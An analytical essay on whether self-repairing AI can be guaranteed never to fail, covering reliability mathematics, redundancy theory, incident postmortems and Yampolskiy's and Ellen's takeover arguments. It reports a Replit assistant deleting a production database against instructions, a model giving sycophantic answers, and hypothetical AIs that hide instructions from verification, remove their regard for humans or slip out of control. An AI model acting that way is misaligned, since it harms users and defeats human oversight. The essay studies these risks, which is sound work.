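# Whether AI systems can be guaranteed never to malfunction, even when they can repair themselves

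## What malfunction, repair and guarantee mean

A self-repairing system detects and corrects defects in itself. For decades, operating systems have restarted crashed programs and memory chips have corrected flipped bits. AI widens the scope of such repair, because a system that writes software can also change the software it runs on, and one that helps to train models might retrain itself. Some authors hold that every complex system eventually fails, including one that can repair itself. Others hold that spare parts, mathematical proof or well-founded confidence can keep a system from failing for as long as anyone needs it. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the words "malfunction", "repair" and "guarantee" in different senses.

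### From fault to failure

Computer engineers divide what most people call a malfunction into three stages, using definitions widely adopted from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a defect, such as a wrong line of code or a broken transistor. It can lie dormant for years until some input or condition triggers it. It then produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. A failure, or malfunction, occurs only if the error makes the system deliver something other than what it should to its users. Many errors never cause a failure, for example because the program overwrites the wrong value before anything reads it, or because a redundant component supplies the right one.

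*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, describes a case of this in ordinary software. In August 2025, a fault in the code that distributes requests among servers sent some short requests to servers meant for very long texts. The error was a request on the wrong server, and the failure was a poor answer. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. On August 29, a routine change in load balancing sent more traffic through the same faulty code, and the hourly share peaked at 16% two days later.

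Another bug from the same weeks was closer to the language model itself and affected how it chose each token (a word or part of a word). For each token it writes, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the surrounding software draws one from among the most likely. The fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Under certain configurations, a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens returned wrong results. An older workaround had hidden this until engineers removed it in late August. The error was a list of candidates missing the most probable token, and the failure, which did not always follow, was a worse answer. Anthropic missed the problem in testing partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes as it continues writing.

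Whether an outcome counts as a failure depends on the specification, the statement of what the system should do. Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification. For example, a till that rounds every price down to the whole euro is malfunctioning only if its specification requires it to charge the cents. Avižienis and colleagues note that a system can meet its specification and still fail its users, because whoever wrote the specification misdescribed the job. People may recognize such a failure only from its consequences, and they may disagree about whether it is one, which is why Avižienis and colleagues say failures can be "subjective and disputable".

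This awkward case is close to the normal one for a learned system. A language model picks up its own strategies in training, rather than having its behaviour written line by line. Anthropic acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model's developers do not understand how it does most of what it does. Claude, for instance, declines by default to answer questions about unfamiliar things, but researchers found that internal "known entity" circuits can override the refusal, sometimes wrongly, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. The wrongly active circuit is an error, and an invented answer is a failure. The fault is somewhere in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a line of code that someone could point to.

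The specification is also incomplete. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in metaphors. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality but unintentionally favoured such metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. A feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. One such metaphor is harmless, and nobody had decided beforehand how many would be too many, so a guarantee against malfunction would have had to cover a problem that nobody had thought of.

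### Reliability and availability

Reliability, R(t), is the probability that a system works without failure from the start until time t. The failure rate, h(t), is the chance of failure per unit of time at time t, given that the system has worked until t. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, compares the failure rate to a speedometer reading, which holds for the present instant and may change in the next.

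The two quantities determine each other. In a short interval dt, a fraction h(t)·dt of the surviving systems fails, so R falls by h(t)·R(t)·dt. Dividing by R(t) shows that h(t) is minus the slope of ln R(t). Now let the rate be a constant λ. Since the system works at the start, R(0) = 1 and ln R(0) = 0. The logarithm then falls in a straight line, ln R(t) = -λt, which gives

R(t) = exp(-λt).

If systems fail at a constant rate λ, their mean time to failure is 1/λ, and only about 37% of them last that long. The exponential distribution is the only lifetime distribution with a constant failure rate. It suits the long middle of a product's life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in (NIST, *Exponential*).

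Software does not wear out, and a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Software still has a failure rate because it is uncertain when such an input will next arrive, as Littlewood (2000) explained in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Butler and Finelli derive the same exponential from this uncertainty. If each input causes a failure with a small probability p, and K inputs arrive per hour, the chance of no failure in t hours is (1 - p) to the power Kt, which is very nearly exp(-Kpt). The failure rate is therefore Kp. This rate applies to the program in a particular environment, so a change in traffic can raise it while the code stays the same, as happened with Anthropic's routing fault.

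*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) also applies the formula to AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. It proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of a task, with the task's length measured by the time a human would need. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord has since concluded that this chance falls as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that published success curves cannot settle whether it does.

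Availability is uptime divided by total time. The NASA engineer Tim Adams stresses in *Availability* (2016) that availability, unlike reliability, takes account of downtime, and that a buyer should find out which of the two a requirement is about. For a system that alternates between working and recovering, availability is the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair.

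A system that fails on average every 1,000 hours and recovers in 36 seconds (0.01 hours) has an availability of 1,000 / 1,000.01, or 99.999%. It is down for about five minutes a year, in eight or nine short outages. If failures keep arriving at the same rate, the chance of a year (8,760 hours) without any is exp(-8.76), about 0.016%. According to the formulas in Adams (2017), *Formulas*, availability settles at a fixed value over longer periods, while the chance of running without a failure approaches zero.

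Repairing a system after it fails shortens the outage, which raises availability. Repair raises reliability only if it corrects an error before the error becomes a failure. The table shows the example with each kind of repair.

| System | Availability | Chance of a year without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails every 1,000 hours, recovers in 36 seconds | 99.999% | 0.016% |
| Same, but recovers in 3.6 seconds | 99.9999% | 0.016% |
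| Recovers in 36 seconds, but corrects 99 of every 100 errors before they cause a failure | 99.99999% | 92% |

The job determines which column matters. The AAS, a planned replacement for the US air traffic control system, originally had to keep its downtime below 3 seconds a year. The 1994 contract relaxed that limit to 5 minutes, which the system in the table's first row comes close to meeting. Littlewood contrasts such a target with the one for aircraft flight control, which may be a failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The system in the first row fails a million times too often to meet that requirement.

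### Kinds of self-repair

Repairs differ in how deep they reach. From shallow to deep, a system can resort to:

1. Retry. The system repeats the step that went wrong or tries another route. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how well AI agents cope with faults by making their tools time out or return errors, then dividing the success rate under these conditions by the normal one.
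2. Restart. This clears the working state, along with whatever errors have piled up in it. Some operators restart healthy programs as a precaution, since leaked memory and rounding errors accumulate while a program runs.
3. Return to a saved state. The system goes back to a version from before the trouble began. OpenAI did this in 2025 after an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, a case that Willison (2025) called a "personality bug".
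4. Replacement of a part. A spare takes over. An identical spare helps against a broken chip but has the same design faults as the original.
5. Patching of code. Anthropic corrected its routing logic, and it got round the compiler bug by swapping the approximate search for an exact one.
6. Retraining. New data or new rewards change the model's weights. The goblin habit called for a repair at this level, and OpenAI removed the reward that had caused it.
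7. Rewriting of the repair mechanism itself. The system changes the tests and procedures by which it finds defects and chooses fixes.

Retrying, restarting and rolling back remove an error but often leave the underlying fault in place, so the same conditions may trigger it again. Patching and retraining target the fault but can introduce new ones. Rewriting the repair mechanism is the deepest kind of repair because every later repair depends on the result. Avižienis and colleagues call fault tolerance "recursive" for a related reason: the mechanisms that protect a system need protection themselves.

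People did the repairing in several of these examples, so whether they count as self-repair depends on what the "self" includes. Avižienis and colleagues call the work maintenance when an outside agent takes part, but they add that the system and its repairers together form a larger system that tolerates its own faults. On that view, Anthropic and its models already make up a self-repairing system. An AI that took over the engineers' part of the work would be new. It might also change itself for reasons other than repair. The wider term self-modification covers any change a system makes to its own code, weights or instructions.

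More capable AI systems are not automatically better at recovering from failures. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years, while capability had improved greatly. They define reliability more broadly than engineers do, as an average of how consistent, robust and predictable an agent is.

### Failures that end repair

All seven kinds of repair need a working repairer and something left to repair, and a failure is unrecoverable when it removes either. No technician can reach a deep space probe, so if the circuit that restarts its computer burns out, the probe is lost. In other cases the repairer still works, but the thing it protected has been destroyed. A flight computer that restarts within 36 seconds has excellent availability, but an unstable aircraft may not stay in the air that long. Whether a failure is recoverable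 also depends heavily on preparation. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database against instructions. Such a deletion is an ordinary failure if the data can be restored from an intact backup, but unrecoverable if there is no such backup.

Even a small share of unrecoverable failures makes permanent failure likely in the long run. Suppose one in a thousand of the 1,000-hour system's failures is unrecoverable, an average of one per million hours. The chance of an unrecoverable failure is a little under 1% within a year, but about 58% within a century. After such a failure, availability stays at zero, however quickly the system recovered from earlier ones.

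### Four meanings of "guaranteed never to malfunction"

In the strictest sense, a guarantee means that stated assumptions about the hardware, the inputs and the specification logically imply that no failure can occur. Avižienis and colleagues reject this for real systems, which they regard as "never totally available, reliable, safe, or secure" because some faults are unavoidable.

A guarantee can also mean a positive probability of never failing. This requires R(t) to level off above zero, which happens only if the failure rate falls fast enough over time. A constant positive rate λ doesn't work, because exp(-λt) goes to zero. The usual lifetime models exclude the possibility by definition, since NIST defines them so that the proportion of failed units approaches one over time. Using such a model to conclude that everything eventually fails is therefore circular.

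Aviation engineers require the probability of failure over a finite life to stay below a small limit. Butler and Finelli say the limit for life-critical systems is usually between one in ten million and one in a billion, for missions of one to ten hours. A system can meet this standard and still be certain to fail eventually. At a constant rate of one failure per billion hours, for example, the probability of eventual failure is one, and the average time to failure is about 114,000 years.

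In its least demanding sense, a guarantee means that the system will sometimes fail but will recover before the failure matters. The downtime limit for the air traffic control system was a guarantee of this kind, which is of little use where a failure may be unrecoverable.

Disputes about self-repairing AI often depend on which of these guarantees is meant. If every complex system eventually fails, then no such system can be logically certain never to fail, or even have a positive probability of never failing. It could still have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. People who reply that engineers can make failure as rare as they like usually mean a bound of this kind, so both sides can be right about the same machine. The ambiguity is harder to ignore when an AI runs indefinitely, because a bound over a finite life is meaningless unless the length of that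 life is specified.

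## The view that every complex system eventually fails

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that nobody can keep an advanced AI free of serious failure for ever, and that self-modification makes this even harder. Remmelt Ellen, who helped to organise the protest group Stop AI, reaches a similar conclusion by considering machines that never stop learning. Decades earlier, the sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. All three hold that nobody can rule out failure with logical certainty, which few engineers would dispute. Yampolskiy and Ellen also claim that the AI systems they describe have no real chance of never failing, and that claim needs much more support.

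### A record of failures

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) starts from a list of sixteen AI failures. The first is the General Problem Solver (1959), a program that could not solve real-world problems. Later entries include an early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack (1983), a factory robot that killed a man (2015) and a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter (2016). The list leaves out hacking and gives only the first occurrence of each kind of failure.

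They generalise from this record: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They admit that this may seem trivial, but they use it to predict that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny, that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients whom a human doctor would not, and that a robot on Mars will misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater. A general AI could fail in all the ways that specialised systems do, and in new ways that combine those failures.

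The record supports a high base rate of failure, and anyone who deploys a new AI should expect it to get something wrong. But a list that includes only failures cannot show what share of systems fail, or how often. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker see an exponential trend in the list, and ten of its sixteen entries come from 2015 and 2016. But far more AI was in use by then, so the count could have risen even if each system had become more reliable.

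Even if every complex system so far had failed, it would not be certain that the next one will. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from past cases alone, puts the chance that the next system fails at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if all n earlier ones failed. After 1,000 failures in 1,000 cases, that is 99.9%, and it stays below 100% however many more failures are added.

The generalisation also relies on a strict definition of failure. One of the listed failures is a game that the Go program AlphaGo lost in 2016, in a match it won four games to one against one of the best players in the world. The loss counts as a failure if AlphaGo's specification was to win every game, but not if it was to beat a champion. Almost every AI fails quickly by the stricter standard, but this is little evidence about catastrophes.

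In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), Fridman objected that it is a big leap from getting a model to do something unintended to the destruction of civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that today's failures are limited by what today's systems can do, and that the damage will grow with their capabilities. This follows only if serious failures are about as hard to prevent as minor ones. In airliners, seat-back screens fail far more often than flight controls, because engineers put far more effort into the flight controls.

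### "Just wait longer"

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker find the same pattern in the history of security. Thieves have picked locks, prisoners have escaped from the strictest prisons, and hackers have broken cryptographic protocols. They write that no safety or security measure in thousands of years has avoided eventual failure. They conclude that every security system will eventually fail, and they call this the Fundamental Theorem of Security, adding, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." They also argue that making a general AI safe is at least as hard as making a human being safe, which law, religion and education have never reliably done.

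The theorem is really a maxim, since it comes without a proof. According to it, every system eventually fails. No finite record can refute that, because a lock that has held for a century might still give way next year. The maxim could still be true, as it is for any system with a constant positive failure rate. But it contains no rate, so it fits a system that lasts 100,000 years as well as one that breaks next week. It also overlooks systems that people retire before they fail, such as a lock that still works when builders demolish the house.

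Yampolskiy cares about eventual failure because he expects no second chance if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) destroys humanity, whereas a bank can replace a stolen credit card. He and Spellchecker conclude that a "probabilistically safe system" is the best anyone can achieve, and they consider it inadequate. Aircraft engineers have also only ever achieved probabilistic safety, though they can learn from crashes.

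### The perpetual safety machine

In the 2024 interview, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine". Fridman had asked how likely such an AI was to destroy civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy replied that this amounts to asking whether people can write the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. He said greater effort might raise the probability of safety to 99.9% or higher, but never to 100%, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a century will still have problems. Such a system would make about 3 × 10^18 decisions, so even an error rate of one in a billion billion would produce about three errors.

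Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to reconstruct the reasoning of the podcast's guests. An abridged version of Yampolskiy's argument has eight premises, which run as follows in slightly rearranged order:

1. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
2. Permanent control of a superintelligence is like a perpetual safety machine.
3. To guarantee permanent safety is to create the most complex software ever with zero bugs and keep it so for at least a century.
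4. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
5. AI systems keep learning and eventually modify themselves, while they interact with the world and with malevolent people.
6. An existential failure allows no second chance.
7. Formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it.
8. A self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself, which makes lasting guarantees about it impossible.

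Yampolskiy never stated the fourth premise. The models inferred it from the rest of the argument.

Safety does not require zero bugs. A bug can stay harmless for years, so a system with thousands of them could in principle run for a century without an unrecoverable failure. Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, but this is partly because no such software has existed for even a century. The first program stored in a computer's electronic memory ran in 1948.

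The lack of a second chance makes a failure worse but no more likely. It does explain much of the disagreement, though. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, another guest on the podcast, who thinks people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from the damage a bad one does.

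### A machine that never stops learning

Ellen's essay *Designing for perpetual control* develops the comparison with perpetual motion. Ellen imagines a "perpetual learning machine" that keeps modifying itself in response to the world and can run without human help. Each change allows many others, so the machine has a vast number of possible paths. Ellen supposes that only a tiny fraction of the paths that keep the machine running are also safe for something it does not need, such as humanity. Given enough time, the machine will end up on an unsafe path.

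It would not matter that few paths are safe if the machine could steer along one. Turning a car's steering wheel at random would almost always cause a crash, but most drives end safely because the driver steers. Ellen's case therefore depends on the limits of control. To protect humans, the machine must sense what is happening, model its surroundings, simulate the effects of its actions, compare them with what it is supposed to protect, and correct them. Each step is imperfect. Sensors cover only part of the world, the model is simpler than the world, and a small disturbance can grow large before a correction arrives. The machine cannot correct an effect it never noticed, and its own learning changes the effects it has to track.

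These limits are real, but control only has to catch the effects that would destroy what people want to protect, and Ellen does not estimate how many of those it would miss.

Physics rules out perpetual motion far more decisively. Because no machine can put out more energy than it takes in, a physicist can reject any design for a perpetual motion machine without examining how it works. Nobody has found a corresponding law for safety, with a measurable quantity that every self-modifying machine must run out of. Ellen says that if someone derives a "control inequality", under which safety would always require more control than a machine can have, other researchers should try to verify it. In a 2024 forum discussion, Ellen said that a model meant to show such a limit was not yet in mathematical notation.

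A perpetual motion machine also has to work without any outside supply, whereas a self-repairing system can draw on electricity, spare parts and new information. A refrigerator, for example, uses outside power to keep food cold for years against the natural flow of heat. Ellen accepts that no real machine will run for ever and treats the perpetual learning machine as an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient engine in a physics textbook. The longer a real AI system has to stay safe, the more closely it resembles this idealisation. The analogy doesn't show how close the resemblance would be over a century.

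One commenter on the essay pointed out that humanity also seems to be a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic should apply to it. Ellen has argued that humans, unlike machines, share the same bodily needs, and that whoever ruins the conditions for human life dies too.

### Normal accidents

Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) rests on detailed studies of particular industries, beginning with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied the steam generators with water stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve on the reactor then stuck open, although a control room light made it appear shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before anyone stopped the leak. Each fault was manageable by itself, but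 nobody had foreseen the combination.

Perrow traces such accidents to two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mix-up in one department rarely causes the others to fail. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its managers also face a dilemma. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures.

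Perrow calls accidents in these systems "normal" because they arise from the system's structure, though they may be rare. He recommended abandoning nuclear power but keeping and improving air travel and chemical plants, so he did not consider all risky technologies equally doomed. His theory gives reasons to expect that care alone will not eliminate accidents in some systems, but it has no formula for complexity or coupling, so it cannot show how long any particular system will last.

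### Why self-repair might make matters worse

Yampolskiy argues that self-modification undermines verification. People can check fixed code once and rely on the result, but if a system keeps rewriting its code, they have to show after each change that the important properties still hold. The system might also leave instructions for itself in a file or on another computer and follow them later, and a proof about the original program would not cover those instructions. Whether a system can do this depends on what it can write to and read from, although in the reconstruction of his argument it always can.

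Yampolskiy does not think the system's own checks solve the problem. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that self-verification is circular, like calling yourself the greatest person in the world. A second AI doing the checking would also be software and need its own checker. In an earlier interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he discussed a chain of agents in which each helps control a slightly more intelligent one. He welcomed research on this proposal but warned that every added agent and step creates more possibilities for error.

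An intelligent system that repairs itself could also misjudge what is broken. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker observe that clever people often try to rid themselves of biases, and that some who grew up religious come to see their faith as one. A superintelligence might likewise see its "soft spot for humans" as a bias and remove it, considering the change a successful repair.

Ellen worries more that self-repair would end a machine's dependence on living people. In the forum discussion, a critic noted that people and automated systems in semiconductor factories notice and correct errors before they build up and kill everyone there. Ellen replied that a factory also depends on living workers and suppliers, and would have to stop if it harmed too many of them. A machine that could maintain itself and make its own spare parts would not have that constraint. Ellen expects the parts that spread to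 be those that help create the conditions for making more of them. Some of these conditions, such as the extreme heat needed to melt silicon, are deadly to humans. The machine could then make the Earth uninhabitable while keeping itself in excellent repair.

The critic doubted that anyone could be 99% confident of this. People might change the incentives so that harmless AI systems do better than dangerous ones, and respected scientists have drawn wrong conclusions from evolutionary arguments before.

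Perrow's distrust of added safety devices also applies to self-repairing AI, though his book is not about it. Each device adds new parts and new interactions. The designers of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added metal plates as a late safety measure. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. An automatic repairer is also an added device, and if it acts faster than people can follow, it makes the system more tightly coupled.

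These are all ways repair can cause harm. But Yampolskiy, Ellen and Perrow don't weigh that harm against the failures that repair prevents, so none of them shows that repair makes failure more likely overall.

### Agents that check one another

Another critic in the forum discussion accepted, for the sake of argument, that an AI agent has at least a small probability ε of malfunctioning in any given year. The critic argued that the agent could split its resources among many agents whose failures are largely uncorrelated. If one malfunctioned, the others could fight and control it, so the yearly risk of catastrophe should be only a fraction of ε.

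Ellen agreed that redundancy can help, especially on a small scale, but doubted that the agents would stay separate. Humans have distinct bodies and exchange information slowly, whereas the parts of a machine network have no such stable boundaries. If one part hijacked another, their failures would no longer be independent. The plan also assumes that the other parts could always restrain one that gained an advantage. They would also need to recognise when it had malfunctioned, which could be very hard if safe and lethal actions look much alike.

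The critic compared the plan to a democracy, in which one crazy person cannot destroy the country. Ellen answered that a democracy consists of humans with similar needs. The critic also asked which theorem limits how far an AI can improve its own reliability, and Ellen pointed to the unfinished model. After a few more exchanges, the critic gave up.

Neither side settled the matter. Splitting up lowers the yearly risk, but even a small constant risk adds up over time, so the critic would need the yearly risk to keep falling. Ellen's replies describe ways the agents might fail together, but to justify a probability above 99%, Ellen would have to show that no arrangement of agents could avoid failing together for long enough.

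### If failure is certain

If the pessimists are right, safety work may make the eventual failure worse. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher, where a fall would probably kill her rather than break a few bones.

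Their argument about AI has the same form:

1. A safety failure will occur. As a working definition, they suggest an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the world can be expected to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

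It follows that people should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not allow it to become more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to improve faster than danger grows. They argue that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step closer to perfection is harder than the last. AI could help with safety, but the balance between its protective and destructive powers would fluctuate, and one bad period might be enough to cause disaster.

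Others would try to limit the damage when a system fails. The philosophers reply that damage is usually harder to undo than to cause. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing in a stone, but cancelling the ripple takes great precision. They make an exception for measures that also help to prevent failure. For example, handles fixed to a rock face would make climbing safer and give a climber something to grab as she fell, so they could be worth providing even if she fell from higher up.

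Cappelen and colleagues also consider the objection that later failures matter too. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and the police can save only the village. If the police save it, the first attack will be larger, but fewer people will die. Cappelen and colleagues agree that the police should save the village, but they doubt that AI is similar, because an early, smaller disaster might make a later one less likely.

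The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose that a failure now would cause 10 units of harm, and that a safety measure would delay the failure to a time when it would cause 20. If failure is certain, the measure doubles the expected harm. If the measure also creates a 60% chance that failure never happens, the expected harm is 0.4 × 20 = 8 units, and the measure is worth taking. But if the later failure would cause 1,000 units of harm, the chance of avoiding it would have to exceed 99% for the measure to be worth taking.

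Self-repair can increase the danger if it removes the small failures that would have led people to stop, while the AI grows more powerful. It can reduce the danger if it also limits the damage when something goes wrong. Failures would matter less if people stopped development while AI was still limited in power. This is close to Yampolskiy's own advice to build narrow AI systems for particular problems and not to build a general superintelligence at all.

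## The view that redundancy can make failure as rare as desired

A machine can be far more reliable than any of its parts if added parts correct one another. Yampolskiy, Ellen and Perrow tend to treat each added part as one more thing that can fail. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build such a machine in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952. Others later made his argument rigorous, so the result is not in doubt. It is less clear whether real systems meet its assumptions and how much of an AI's behaviour it covers.

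### Voting among unreliable parts

Von Neumann asked how a machine could compute reliably if each of its parts sometimes gives a wrong result. He was thinking of brains as well as computers. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his answer because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

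The basic method is to let several copies of a part do the same step and to accept the majority's answer. Suppose that each copy errs 1% of the time, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong if at least two of them err at once, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to err, and the probability falls to about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies makes a wrong majority roughly thirty times rarer. Voting backfires if the copies err more often than not, because the majority is then usually wrong.

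| Copies | Wrong majority if each copy errs 1% of the time | Wrong majority if each copy errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 68% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 71% |

### A voter that can err

If a single voter made of the same parts counts the votes, the answer is wrong about 1% of the time, however many copies feed into it. Von Neumann avoided this problem by waiting until the very end to reduce the copies to one. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit, and each gate (a component that computes one bit from a few others) with a row of gates. Between stages of computation he inserted a "restoring organ", in which many voters each take a few wires from the bundle and output the majority value. Their outputs form a new bundle with fewer wires carrying the wrong bit.

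The computer scientist Peter Gács (2023) illustrates the effect in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*. If each gate errs with probability ε, and a fraction less than 5ε of the wires entering the restoring organ are wrong, then a fraction less than 2ε of those leaving it are wrong. Von Neumann connected the wires to the voters at random, which makes it unlikely that many errors end up in the same vote.

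The effect of repeated voting is easy to calculate for voters with three inputs. Let a be the fraction of wrong wires in a large bundle. A perfect voter would give a wrong output with probability 3a² - 2a³. A voter that flips its output with probability ε turns a into

a′ = ε + (1 - 2ε)(3a² - 2a³).

Suppose ε is 1% and 20% of the wires in a bundle are wrong at the start. Successive rounds reduce this share to 11%, 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1%, and it settles at about 1.03%. The voters keep making new errors, but each round removes nearly all the old ones, so errors don't accumulate.

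This works only while the noise ε is below a threshold. A bundle in which half the wires are wrong carries no information, and voting doesn't change that. If the fraction of wrong wires is slightly lower, at ½ - d, one round changes d to about 1.5(1 - 2ε)d. The bundle improves only if 1.5(1 - 2ε) is greater than 1, so ε must be less than 1/6. At ε = 20% the factor is 0.9, and even a bundle that starts with no wrong wires ends up half wrong. Thicker bundles do not help, because the factor doesn't depend on the number of wires.

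A real computation also needs gates that perform operations other than voting, and these add errors too. Von Neumann's design tolerated an error rate of only about 0.7% per gate. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) lists later improvements. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller raised the threshold for three-input gates to 1/6, which is also the limit for voting alone. William Evans and Nicholas Pippenger reached (3 - √7)/4, or about 8.86%, for two-input gates, the most common kind.

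Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that this last figure is the exact limit for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one place. At or above that noise level, a formula of two-input gates can compute only functions that depend on a limited number of input bits. Unger conjectured that the same limit applies to circuits in general. An upper bound Evans and Leonard Schulman had proved for general circuits is about 14.6%, so some circuits might tolerate more noise than any formula can.

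### The price of reliability

Longer computations need thicker bundles, but not much thicker. With n wires in a bundle, the chance that most of them go wrong in a given step falls roughly as exp(-cn), where c depends on how far the noise is below the threshold. Over N steps, the chance that this happens at least once is at most about N·exp(-cn). To keep it below a limit δ, the designer needs

n ≈ ln(N/δ)/c.

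Suppose the limit δ is one in a million. Going from a million steps to a trillion raises N/δ from 10^12 to 10^18, so the bundles need only 50% more wires for a computation a million times as long. Gács points out that the parts do not have to become more reliable as the machine grows.

The redundancy needed initially can still be high. *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (Lingasubramanian, Alam and Bhanja, 2009) cites a comparison of such methods in which devices that err 1% of the time needed about 1,000-fold redundancy.

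If a single noisy gate delivers the answer at the end of the computation, that gate still errs with probability ε. Failure becomes as rare as desired only if the answer stays in a bundle or something much more reliable reads it out.

### Repair without a repairer

Von Neumann's circuits carry out a computation of a set length and stop. A system that runs indefinitely has to preserve its state while its parts keep making errors, which is why Gács (1986) insists that stored information must be actively maintained. Cellular automata are a simple model of how a system might do this by itself. They are grids of identical cells, and at each step every cell takes a new state that depends on its neighbours. There is no outside repairer, and no cell specialises in repair. In a noisy automaton, each cell sometimes ends up in the wrong state. The most basic test of self-repair is whether a grid that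 started with all zeros remains distinguishable from one that started with all ones.

An obvious rule is for each cell to adopt the majority state among itself and its four nearest neighbours, but this does poorly against large clusters of errors. In a square block of wrong cells, even a corner cell has two wrong neighbours, so three of the five states it counts are wrong and it stays wrong. The block shrinks only if noise happens to correct cells at its edges, and if noise produces the wrong state more often than the right one, a large block grows.

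The Russian mathematician Andrei Toom found that a lopsided vote works much better. Under Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Any cluster of wrong cells fits inside a right-angled triangle whose long side faces north-east. Every cell along that side has correct neighbours to the north and east, which outvote it, so the long side moves inwards by one cell per step. The other two sides do not move, because a cell just outside them has at most one wrong vote out of three. The cluster therefore disappears in a number of steps proportional to its width. Weak noise slows this down but does not stop it, even if all the errors favour the same value. Simulations suggest that the rule tolerates error rates of up to about 6%, though the proofs cover only much weaker noise.

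Toom proved that if every cell in an infinite grid starts at zero and the noise is weak enough, the probability that any particular cell is wrong at any particular time stays below a small bound, however late that time is. The bound shrinks to zero as the noise does. The same holds for a grid that starts with all ones, so the grid can preserve one bit of information forever. At every moment, infinitely many cells are wrong, but they remain a small minority. The proof requires only that any given set of k errors occurs with probability at most ε to the power k, so the errors need not be fully independent.

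In 1988, Gács and John Reif extended this from storing a bit to computing. They took a one-dimensional automaton that can run any program and replaced each of its cells with a plane of copies. At every step, the copies in each plane first correct one another by Toom's rule and then carry out the next step of the program. For a program that uses S cells for T steps, each plane can be finite, with a width proportional to log(ST).

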